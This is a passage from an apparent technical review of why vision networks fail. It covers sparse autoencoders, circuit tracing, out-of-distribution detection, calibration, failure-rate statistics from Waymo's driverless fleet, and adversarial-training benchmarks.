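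The neurons helped researchers explain these errors and find a kind of picture that CLIP would misread. Researchers could not tell from the neurons which pictures it would misread or how often, so Goh and colleagues had to measure the success rates word by word.

Someone might also have guessed the weakness without looking inside the network. CLIP learned from pictures on the web, where the text in a picture often matches the caption, and its developers already knew that it could read. The dollar signs are better evidence that looking inside is useful, because they are not the name of the class, and it is harder to guess that they would make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

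Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders* that suppressing selected internal features made CLIP more resistant to misleading text in images. Of all the failures in this field, errors caused by text labels are the ones researchers have come closest to explaining, predicting and partly preventing by reading a network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

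Since many neurons respond to unrelated things, most recent work looks for features as directions in a layer's activations. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for finding these directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, explains that the idea behind them comes partly from research on biological vision. Neuroscientists had suggested that brains represent information with only a few signals active at a time. When researchers broke natural images down in this way, the resulting signals closely resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex.

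Sharma (2026) gives a simple example in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. A network that recognises 70 families of aircraft divides each picture into 49 squares and describes each square with 768 activations, h. The autoencoder's first part, the encoder, turns these into 8,192 feature strengths, called the sparse code z:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

The second part, the decoder, uses the code to rebuild the original activations:

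ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, and all the columns together are the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = (mean squared difference between ĥ and h) + λ · (mean of |z|)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, rewards accurate copies. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them for each input. Sharma set λ to 0.01. TopK designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature strengths.

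The sparsity penalty can favour a description that does not match the network's own calculation. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activations exactly from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. The feature strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the third direction, even if the network itself uses the first two separately.

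Researchers usually measure the quality of the copy by its explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. Sharma's autoencoder reached 0.9978 on new pictures. Some of its features responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as the windows of business jets or the struts between a biplane's wings. Others were mixed, including one that responded to the Boeing 737's rear landing gear and sometimes to its engines.

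### Circuits built from features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the method to every layer of three vision transformers. The researchers labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. In a blind comparison, both they and 16 non-experts rated features as more interpretable than neurons in every layer, so searching for directions seems to overcome part of the problem that Zimmermann and colleagues found. Features in the early layers mostly concerned colours and lines, and later ones concerned objects and their parts. Features in the middle layers, such as those for the gap between two objects, were harder to interpret.

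In one transformer, contrast features fed into line detectors, which fed into curve detectors, much as in InceptionV1. The two designs differ a lot, so this is good evidence that researchers can reuse some of what they learn from one network when studying another.

To trace how an answer arises, the researchers estimated how strongly each feature u affects the class score m through a feature d in the next layer:

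I(u → d) = (slope of m with respect to d) × (slope of d with respect to u) × (u − u′)

Here u′ is the feature's median activation across the images. The researchers picked the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the previous layer that were most important to those, and so on back to the first layer. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the resulting circuit started with features for green, added features for round shapes in the middle layers, and ended with a feature specific to Granny Smiths.

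They tested such circuits by measuring how much of the class score the chosen features could account for. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, these features accounted for 82 to 94 percent of the score in the three networks, compared with 27 to 30 percent for randomly chosen features. This is a strong result, but the apple diagram shows only three features per layer, and the average doesn't establish that such a small circuit accounts for as much of the score. A circuit can also include an error term, which represents whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct and which nobody can interpret.

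Unlike most work of this kind, the study also tried to fix a failure. Many ImageNet pictures of freight cars show graffiti, and the network had learned to use graffiti as evidence for the class, a typical shortcut. The researchers found a graffiti feature in the circuit for a single photograph and switched it off, then did the same for the misleading features of six other classes. This raised the chance that a picture of the real object scores higher than one showing only the misleading cue from 0.854 to 0.904 on average, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9 to 84.8 percent.

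The result shows that researchers can use a network's internal features to explain a failure and then reduce it. It doesn't show that they can discover a failure this way, because earlier work had already identified the misleading cues in all seven classes. A method that analysed the full training set for each class reached 0.917, slightly better than switching off the features. Examining the features mainly saved effort, since it needed only one photograph per class.

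### Replacing a network's own layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not the calculation that produced them. Transcoders try to imitate the calculation. Each layer of a vision transformer has an attention part, which moves information between patches of the picture, and another part, usually called the MLP, which processes each patch separately. A transcoder learns to produce the MLP's output from its input by way of a sparse code. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, use a version that combines the codes zᵢ from a layer and all the layers before it:

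ŷⱼ = z₁W₁ⱼ + z₂W₂ⱼ + … + zⱼWⱼⱼ

Here ŷⱼ is the estimated output of the MLP in layer j, and each W is a learned table of weights from one layer to another. The copies typically explained 89 to 95 percent of the variance.

A more demanding test replaces the original MLPs with the copies. The table gives one CLIP model's accuracy on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. The intact model scored 80.4 percent. The "summary position" is an extra position, alongside the patches, that collects information for the final answer.

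| MLPs replaced | Summary position only | Summary position and all patches |
|---|---|---|
| Last 2 layers | 80.7% | 80.6% |
| Last 5 layers | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 layers | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| All 12 layers | 80.9% | 68.9% |

Replacing the MLPs at the summary position alone is a weaker test, because the original MLPs still process every patch of the picture. When copies replace the MLPs at every position, small errors in each layer pass into the next and accumulate. A CLIP model with smaller patches did better with the same type of transcoder, falling from 84.3 to 80.9 percent.

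To predict failures with such a copy, engineers would need it to fail on the same pictures as the original. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee this, and a copy that is more than 11 percentage points less accurate must fail on many pictures that the original gets right.

Chatzoudis and colleagues used the transcoders mainly to find out which layers contribute most to an answer. Removing the most important contribution to the last MLP's output cut accuracy from 80.5 to 74.9 percent, while keeping only the top four contributions left accuracy unchanged. These results locate some of the important calculations but do not describe them in a way that would let a person predict an error. The transcoders also leave out attention, so they cannot explain how the network combines information from different parts of an image.

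### Testing whether the features are meaningful

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how well features can be described in words. They divided photographs into 16 squares and had a model describe each square. A language model read the descriptions for five photographs that strongly activated a feature, along with the activation in each square, and proposed what the feature represents. It then used this explanation to estimate the activations in ten other photographs. The score is the correlation between the estimated and true activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the explanation is no help.

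Researchers tried 27 combinations of autoencoder design, vision model and image collection. The autoencoders explained 89 to 99 percent of the variance, but their average interpretability scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. An autoencoder's accuracy in copying its input is evidently a poor sign that people can understand its parts. Other popular measures of interpretability didn't agree with this score or with each other.

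Part of the low score may come from the test itself. A feature for a subtle curve could be clear to a person and still be lost when a model describes a coarse square in words. In a check with human participants, their scores for individual pictures correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but the check used only 14 pictures and two features, and the plausible range for the correlation is 0.13 to 0.87.

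The human ratings of the transformer features seem more encouraging, but the two studies tested different tasks. Judging that a set of pictures has something in common is easier than predicting how strongly a feature will respond to the next picture, and the second task is closer to what predicting a failure requires.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the features these autoencoders find reflect the network at all. They first created artificial activations by combining 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the known features, while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.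 Autoencoders are therefore likely to miss features for rare objects or situations, which is a particular problem for studying edge cases.

Researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting values. On language models, the constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the ordinary ones 0.90, which shows that a high score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a network uses. The comparison doesn't show that random features are as good as learned ones, because the constraint was fairly loose. Each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value, and the rest of the autoencoder could learn freely.

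The evidence for vision is more limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders for CLIP with completely random ones by looking at the pictures that activated their features. Some trained features in two of the four layers were clearer, but many in the other two were ambiguous. The researchers concluded that the difference was "not always sharp" and reported no scores for this comparison.

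### Features that change between training runs

If an autoencoder finds the real features of a network, retraining it should find them again. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders four times on the same vision model, DINOv2, changing only the random seed. They then paired features across runs to make the pairs as similar as possible. The average cosine similarity was about 0.5, which they interpreted, as a first approximation, as half the features surviving and half being new. The same average would also result from a worse outcome, in which every feature came back much altered.

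In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no close match in the other. Two engineers investigating why a network misidentified a rabbit could find different causes if they used different autoencoders.

Fel and colleagues proposed forcing each feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, and their dictionaries became much more consistent. But *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the improvement to the runs all starting from an identical dictionary. When its experiments removed the shared start, the constraint gave no advantage.

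The same caution applies to a very high figure for a vision-language model. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the features in PaliGemma 2 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 after retraining with a new seed, and that more than 99.5 percent kept the same position among the dictionary's 16,384 entries. Independent runs would put their features in unrelated orders, so the two runs almost certainly started from the same dictionary.

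Instability may be less damaging than it seems. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features recurring in every run carry most of the useful signal. The unstable ones often span the same small set of dimensions each time, but the autoencoder divides that space into different features. However, this evidence appears to come from language models. It also concerns how much features matter on typical inputs, and a feature with little effect on average might still determine the output for an unusual one.

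### Why ordinary images are a poor guide to failures

Researchers have described only a small share of any large vision network. In the study of residual replacement models, researchers labelled 200 features per layer. The feature numbers in one layer run to at least 2,729, so the labels cover at most about 7 percent of that layer's feature dictionary. The dictionary is also incomplete, because the researchers accepted autoencoders that left up to 15 percent of the variance unexplained. These figures measure different things, and nobody has a good way to combine them into a percentage of the network that researchers understand.

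The part of a network's activations that researchers can't explain could contain the cause of a failure. A copy of an attacked CIFAR-10 photograph could capture 98 percent of the variance in its pixels and still omit the whole attack, because changing every pixel value by 8/255 amounts to only about 1.6 percent of that variance. Activations differ from pixels, and an attack usually grows as it passes through the layers, but a small average error doesn't guarantee that the missing part is unimportant.

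Another problem is that researchers name features after the pictures that activate them most. Sharma describes some features as responding "exclusively" to one aircraft type, but bases this on the 50 strongest responses in a test set of about 1,000 cropped photographs of aircraft. The same feature might respond to a crane or a bridge. Two descriptions of a feature can fit every available picture and still imply different responses to a new one, and a network's mistakes often involve pictures unlike those the researchers looked at.

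The apple circuit, for example, runs from green to round to Granny Smith, and nothing in it concerns writing. This may be entirely accurate for the network and photograph in that study. But if someone had drawn the same diagram for CLIP from photographs of unlabelled apples, it would not have shown that a paper label reading "iPod" could make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. The features that respond to the word are hardly active on those photographs, so a method that ranks features by their importance there would leave them out.

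Adversarial examples are even harder to describe with sparse autoencoders, which assume that a few features explain each input. If superposition contributes to these examples, an attack works by slightly changing many features at once. An autoencoder that keeps only a fixed number of features at each position would leave most of those changes in its reconstruction error. Attackers can also target the autoencoder directly, because it is itself a neural network. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li et al., 2025) found that tiny changes to a language model's input could alter the features an autoencoder reported while hardly affecting the model's own activations. If the same is true in vision, an engineer could see alarming features for a picture that the network recognizes correctly, or normal features for one that it gets wrong.

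## Predicting failures before they happen

Engineers can also try to predict a network's failures without looking inside it, by studying patterns in what it gets right and wrong. These patterns are good for forecasting average accuracy but much less useful for single images.

### Accuracy under new conditions

A network's accuracy on familiar images is often a good guide to its accuracy on images from elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined more than 3,000 models, testing them on images from the same source as their training set and on images from a different source. The two accuracies usually fell close to a straight line:

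Φ⁻¹(accuracy under new conditions) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(accuracy under familiar conditions)

Φ⁻¹ again converts shares to standard deviations, which spreads out values near 0 and 100 percent. The constants a and b depend on how the conditions change but usually very little on the type of model. If a is 0 and b is 0.7, models that get 90, 95 and 99 percent of familiar images right will get about 82, 88 and 95 percent under the new conditions.

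This table gives R², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for:

| Familiar images | New conditions | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A new collection made in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | 2016 to 2018, worst-performing region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet | Other cameras | 0.881 |
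| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Random noise on every pixel | 0.44 |

Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their simplified model, the images of two classes follow bell curves, and the new conditions shift the images in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that direction is almost at right angles to the one a classifier relies on, so the shift does little harm. The remaining effect comes from changes in the distance between the classes and in the noise, which affect every classifier according to the same rule. The rule fails if someone who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, so it can't be used to predict how classifiers will perform under attack.

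Accuracy on familiar images can also fail to predict accuracy on new ones when there is no attacker. Models that were 95 percent accurate on familiar slides of breast tissue scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on slides from a hospital that had supplied no training images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that models that do better on familiar images can even do worse on new ones when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features.

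To plot the line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy in new conditions, developers need labelled images from those conditions, which a hospital about to install a system may not have. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) shows that the share of images on which two models agree often follows nearly the same line, and developers can measure agreement without labels.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting accuracy under new conditions and found that they failed where groups in the data carried a strong spurious correlation. Five methods did reasonably well on a collection divided by type of object, which involved no such correlation. Their rank correlations with actual performance averaged 0.64 to 0.79, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Forecasts of accuracy are therefore least reliable when a network has learned a shortcut, and its developers may not know that it has.

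### Confidence and calibration

The simplest way to predict whether a network will misread a particular image is to look at its confidence, the highest percentage the softmax gives to any class. Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers with 80 percent confidence are right. To check this, developers sort test images into bands by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

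ECE = Σ (share of images in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 images fall in a band with 95 percent confidence and 90 percent accuracy, and the other 400 in a band with 70 percent confidence and 60 percent accuracy. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

Networks are often overconfident, and *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes calibration as a remedy. A common method divides all the class scores by a constant, which developers choose using held-back images. For example, dividing scores of 3, 2 and 1 by two changes the network's confidence in each class from 67%, 24% and 9% to 51%, 31% and 19%. The network gives the same answers, including the same mistakes, but with less confidence.

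Good calibration isn't enough to identify individual mistakes. A network that is right 97 percent of the time and assigns 97 percent confidence to every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which 3 percent are wrong.

Uncertainty estimates can also become much worse under distribution shift, according to *ShiftGuard* (2026), which evaluates ways of deciding when to reject a classifier's answer. Shortcuts are especially troublesome because they can produce confident errors. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates this with inputs that have two features, one that determines the class and one that only tends to accompany it in the training data. If a classifier learns to add the two and answer "positive" when the total is above zero, it will misclassify an input with values of 1 and −4, which belongs to the positive class but has a total of −3.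 It will also be more confident in that error than in its correct answer for an ordinary input with values of 1 and 1, whose total is 2.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to detect images that differ from the training data. A detector gives each image a score for how unusual it is and flags those above a threshold. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares the activations h in the network's last internal layer with the average activations μ_c for each class c:

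squared distance = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c), for the class c that makes it smallest

The matrix Σ records how much the activations normally vary. If their standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a departure of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 16 in the second.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The detector for unfamiliar images had a 0.537 chance of rating a random dog as more unusual than a random image from the familiar classes, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its activations for the two overlapped heavily.

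Networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes had similar trouble. Keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from unfamiliar images improved the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unfamiliar images made the detector worse on others, so engineers would have to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images to expect. Even a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate the harder collections from the familiar images.

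Li and colleagues conclude that no method relying on the same activations can reduce these errors. That conclusion is a little too strong, because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might have found a difference it missed. They accept that existing detectors sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks. Their main objection still seems right, since a network trained to separate some classes won't necessarily learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

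### Why unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag some images that a network reads correctly and miss some that it gets wrong. A network trained on daytime photographs may still read a stop sign correctly at night under orange street lamps. Networks also often make errors on familiar images, such as test images from the same source as the training set. Some of these images may be ambiguous, such as a photograph of a cat at an angle that makes it look like a small dog.

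Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images can miss most of a system's errors. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images, of which 500 are unfamiliar, and misreads 150 of the unfamiliar images and 285 of the 9,500 familiar ones. The detector would flag all 500 unfamiliar images but catch only 150 of the 435 errors, or about a third. The system would have read 70% of the flagged images correctly.

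The warnings are still useful, because unfamiliar images in this example are ten times as likely as familiar ones to be misclassified. They also matter when no right answer is available, as with the dog shown to a network whose only labels are aeroplane, cat and truck.

### Deciding which answers to reject

Failure detection tries to identify errors directly. The system answers only if a score s(x) reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise declines to answer or passes the image to a person. As *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) explains, an ideal score would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. The usual baseline for s(x) is the softmax confidence. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) describes the same procedure for CLIP, whose confidence comes from how closely an image matches a written description of each class.

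Researchers judge a score by its risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of images the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a network misreads 50 of 1,000 images. If it declines the 200 it is least confident about and 40 of the errors are among them, coverage is 80 percent and risk falls from 5 percent to 10 in 800, or 1.25 percent. With an ideal score, the network could avoid every error by declining just 50 images. The area under the curve summarises performance over all thresholds, and a smaller area is better.

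Developers can also choose the threshold so that the error rate on accepted images stays below a chosen limit with a stated probability. They test the network on labelled images and calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. The guarantee covers the average over accepted images from the same source as the test images, not any particular answer.

Researchers have tried many alternatives to softmax confidence. Some train a separate network to predict errors, while others combine networks that started from different random weights, an approach described in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025). *ShiftGuard* reports that simple confidence scores have repeatedly proved hard to beat in large comparisons once the classifier is well trained, and that results depend on the classifier and the score. Li and colleagues likewise describe softmax confidence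 as highly competitive for detecting unfamiliar images.

Failure detection therefore identifies some of the images that a network is likely to misread, and a system that can hand doubtful cases to a person may benefit a great deal. The errors that remain are the confident ones, which include many of those caused by shortcuts and attacks. But the most dependable score is not based on superposition, non-robust features or any other proposed mechanism. Outside toy networks, where researchers could calculate attacks from the directions of the features, knowing the mechanisms has done little to help predict individual failures. This supports the second premise of the argument that understanding is partial.

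### Searching for groups with high error rates

Developers can look for groups of images that a network handles badly, a level of detail between average accuracy and single images. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that high average accuracy can hide unacceptably low accuracy on some groups. If a network reads 98 percent of ordinary signs correctly but only 40 percent of snow-covered ones, and 5 percent of the signs are snow-covered, its overall accuracy is about 95 percent.

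If developers already suspect that snow causes errors, they can label the snowy images and measure accuracy on them. An automated search is meant to find failures that developers do not already suspect. It usually runs the network on labelled test images, uses a second model to turn each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, and looks for clusters of similar images with many errors. A vision-language model can then generate a description of a cluster, such as "signs partly covered by snow", which people check against new images.

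The check is essential because a search through many groups will find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose a network has a true error rate of 5 percent everywhere, and the search divides the test images into 1,000 groups of 50. About three of these groups will have measured error rates of 16 percent or more.

A search also misses any group that is absent from the test images. A situation that occurs once in 10,000 images will appear about once in a test set of that size, and one error does not form a cluster. The search can miss other groups because the second model does not pick up what their members have in common. It might sort X-rays by the shape of the lungs and ignore the metal marker at the edge that caused the network's errors. Even a successful search finds only a group with a high error rate, like the shadowed speed limit signs, 28 percent of which the van's network misread.

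### What a record without failures proves

Safety engineers also want to know how often a system will fail in ways that have not yet happened. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent level:

p ≈ 3/n

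After 3,000 images without an error, the error rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. This bound comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of error-free images. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

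Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. If self-driving cars caused 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it. Injuries are much more common, so 161 million miles would be enough to show the same improvement for them.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275-million-mile estimate, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without a bell curve. It matters little for the estimates of billions of miles, because a fleet driving that far would have dozens of fatal crashes.

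A more serious problem is that the rule assumes the same chance of failure on every mile. A software update can change that chance, as Waymo's August 2025 release did for stopped school buses. Miles driven before an update are still relevant if the change was small, but the formula doesn't measure how relevant they are. Waymo's fleet covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If the company counted only one quarter's miles for a new version and nobody died, the rule would exclude only death rates above 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate.

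A new city causes a similar problem. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026 without a crash that caused serious injury or death. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.35 such crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22 there, so the Atlanta record alone cannot show that the cars are safer by this measure. In Los Angeles, 67 million miles without such a crash give a limit of 0.045, well below the human rate of 0.15. Combining the two cities gives a stronger result only if the cars perform similarly in both.

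### How many kinds of surprise remain

The rule of three limits how often failures occur but gives no indication of whether the next one will be familiar. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, addresses this. Suppose engineers have recorded N surprises and sorted them into kinds, and N₁ of these kinds have occurred exactly once. Then

chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ N₁/N

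If 300 kinds of failure have each occurred once among 1,000 surprise failures, the estimated chance that the next one will be of a new kind is 30 percent. A failure picked at random from the 1,000 has a 30 percent chance of being the only one of its kind, in which case it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 999.

At one surprise every 10,000 miles, a fleet covering 4 million miles a week would meet 400 surprises a week. At first, about 120 of them would be of new kinds, and that number would fall as the list grew. A company can use the estimate to judge how incomplete its list is and to help decide how much more testing to do, but not to learn what the missing kinds are.

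The estimate assumes that the surprises are independent draws from an unchanging set of situations. If one flood produces 200 nearly identical reports, the total number of surprises (N) rises while the number of kinds seen only once (N₁) stays the same, and the estimate is too low. The result also depends on how finely engineers sort the surprises. If "sofa on the road" and "mattress on the road" are separate kinds, more kinds will have occurred only once than if both count as "furniture on the road".

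A software update removes some surprises and creates others, so counts of surprises from before the update no longer describe the system. A list of surprises compiled in Phoenix would badly underestimate the chance of a new one in a snowy city, because snowploughs and lane markings buried under snow could not have appeared on it.

### Whether failure rates are enough

Regulators may reasonably argue that they don't need to predict individual failures. They approve medicines without knowing which patients will suffer side effects, and they could likewise approve a driverless car if it crashes less often than human drivers do.

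Robotaxis now provide fairly strong evidence for this argument. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
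| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo's total mileage is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't meet their test, because Waymo doesn't claim that its cars were involved in no deaths. The company considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison of death rates, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries.

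*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a separate analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. The analysis was independent but used mileage data from Waymo. It covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small.

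Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that critics consider the average human driver an easy standard, because the figures include old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims, conducted with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer claims for bodily injury than recent models driven by people. This answers only part of the objection, because those drivers could still have been distracted or drunk. But the differences are so large that a stricter standard would probably reduce Waymo's advantage without eliminating it.

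The case that rates are enough to justify deployment is therefore quite good for the streets and conditions covered, but weaker elsewhere. The figures exclude freeways, and the cities in the comparison get hardly any snow. Waymo already operates in 15 cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, three times as many as the statistics cover. Other companies generally don't publish their mileage, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

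Even for Waymo, crash rates describe the whole vehicle, including its lidar, planner and remote assistants. They do not measure how often the perception system misreads a scene, because most misreadings cause no crash. They also leave out a car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such aggregate figures can understate edge cases and minor incidents. Crash rates also combine many software versions, so a fault in the latest one may take months to show.

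Thousands of cars running the same software can all make the same mistake on the day that conditions change, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. A past average gives little warning of such a shared failure, and even less of an attacker who has found an image that the software misreads. So companies and regulators who rely on rates need a way to notice quickly when those rates change. IIHS doesn't think the current American reporting system provides one. Its researchers had to read and classify the crash reports themselves, and their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

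## Preventing failures, and whether that needs full understanding

Developers can sometimes prevent a failure that nobody can fully explain. Adversarial training, the most successful defence against altered images, does not depend on any particular theory of why those images fool networks. But it fails to stop many attacks and often does nothing for edge cases.

### Training a network on attacks

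In adversarial training, an attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the developer looks for weights θ that keep the loss low despite it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as a min–max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label and E is the average over the training images. The computer can't solve either half exactly, so it alternates between them:

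1. It takes a batch of training images and adds a small random change to each.
2. It attacks each image with ten steps of the standard iterative search, using a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels.
4. It takes the next batch and searches for new attacks, because the old ones may no longer fool the changed network.

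With these settings, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The search can also miss the worst change, and the training makes the network resistant only to the kind of change that the search makes.

RobustBench, the public benchmark for defended networks, measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a network's figure if someone finds a stronger attack. This table shows some of its results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, as of April 2026:

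| Network | Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse added | 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 2024 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-34-10, an early success of adversarial training | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
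| WideResNet-28-10 without a defence | – | 94.78% | 0% |

The record for robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in six years and then stopped rising. Results are lower on CIFAR-100, where the leading network on RobustBench scores 42.66 percent. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* reports that the Swin-L network reached 62.3 percent on ImageNet with half the budget.

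MeanSparse, a modification that developers add to a model after training, would have held the CIFAR-10 robustness record if models were judged by AutoAttack alone, with 75.28 percent accuracy. A stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks it first, using the higher figure.

Bunzel mainly examines how much ordinary accuracy networks lose when they are made robust. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65 percent on unaltered images, while the best network of any kind gets 99.5 percent, so the robust networks make about thirteen times as many mistakes on these images. Some of the difference comes from better designs and extra training data, but networks trained against attacks also average 7.6 points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For a product that nobody attacks, adversarial training could easily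 do more harm than good.

### A predicted ceiling near 90 percent

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would close the remaining gap. They used image generators to make up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 pictures, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights, and fitted a formula, called a scaling law, to the results:

loss ≈ A/N^α + B/D^β + E

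N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. Poorer artificial images make E larger. The constants α and β are nearly equal, so a developer with 100 times the computing power should make both the network and the training set about ten times as large.

The formula accurately predicted the loss for two sets of artificial images that the researchers had left out of the fit. It also implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of its training data. Using the same amount of computation, the researchers trained a network with less than a third as many weights, and it scored almost a point higher. Their largest network then set the record of 73.71 percent.

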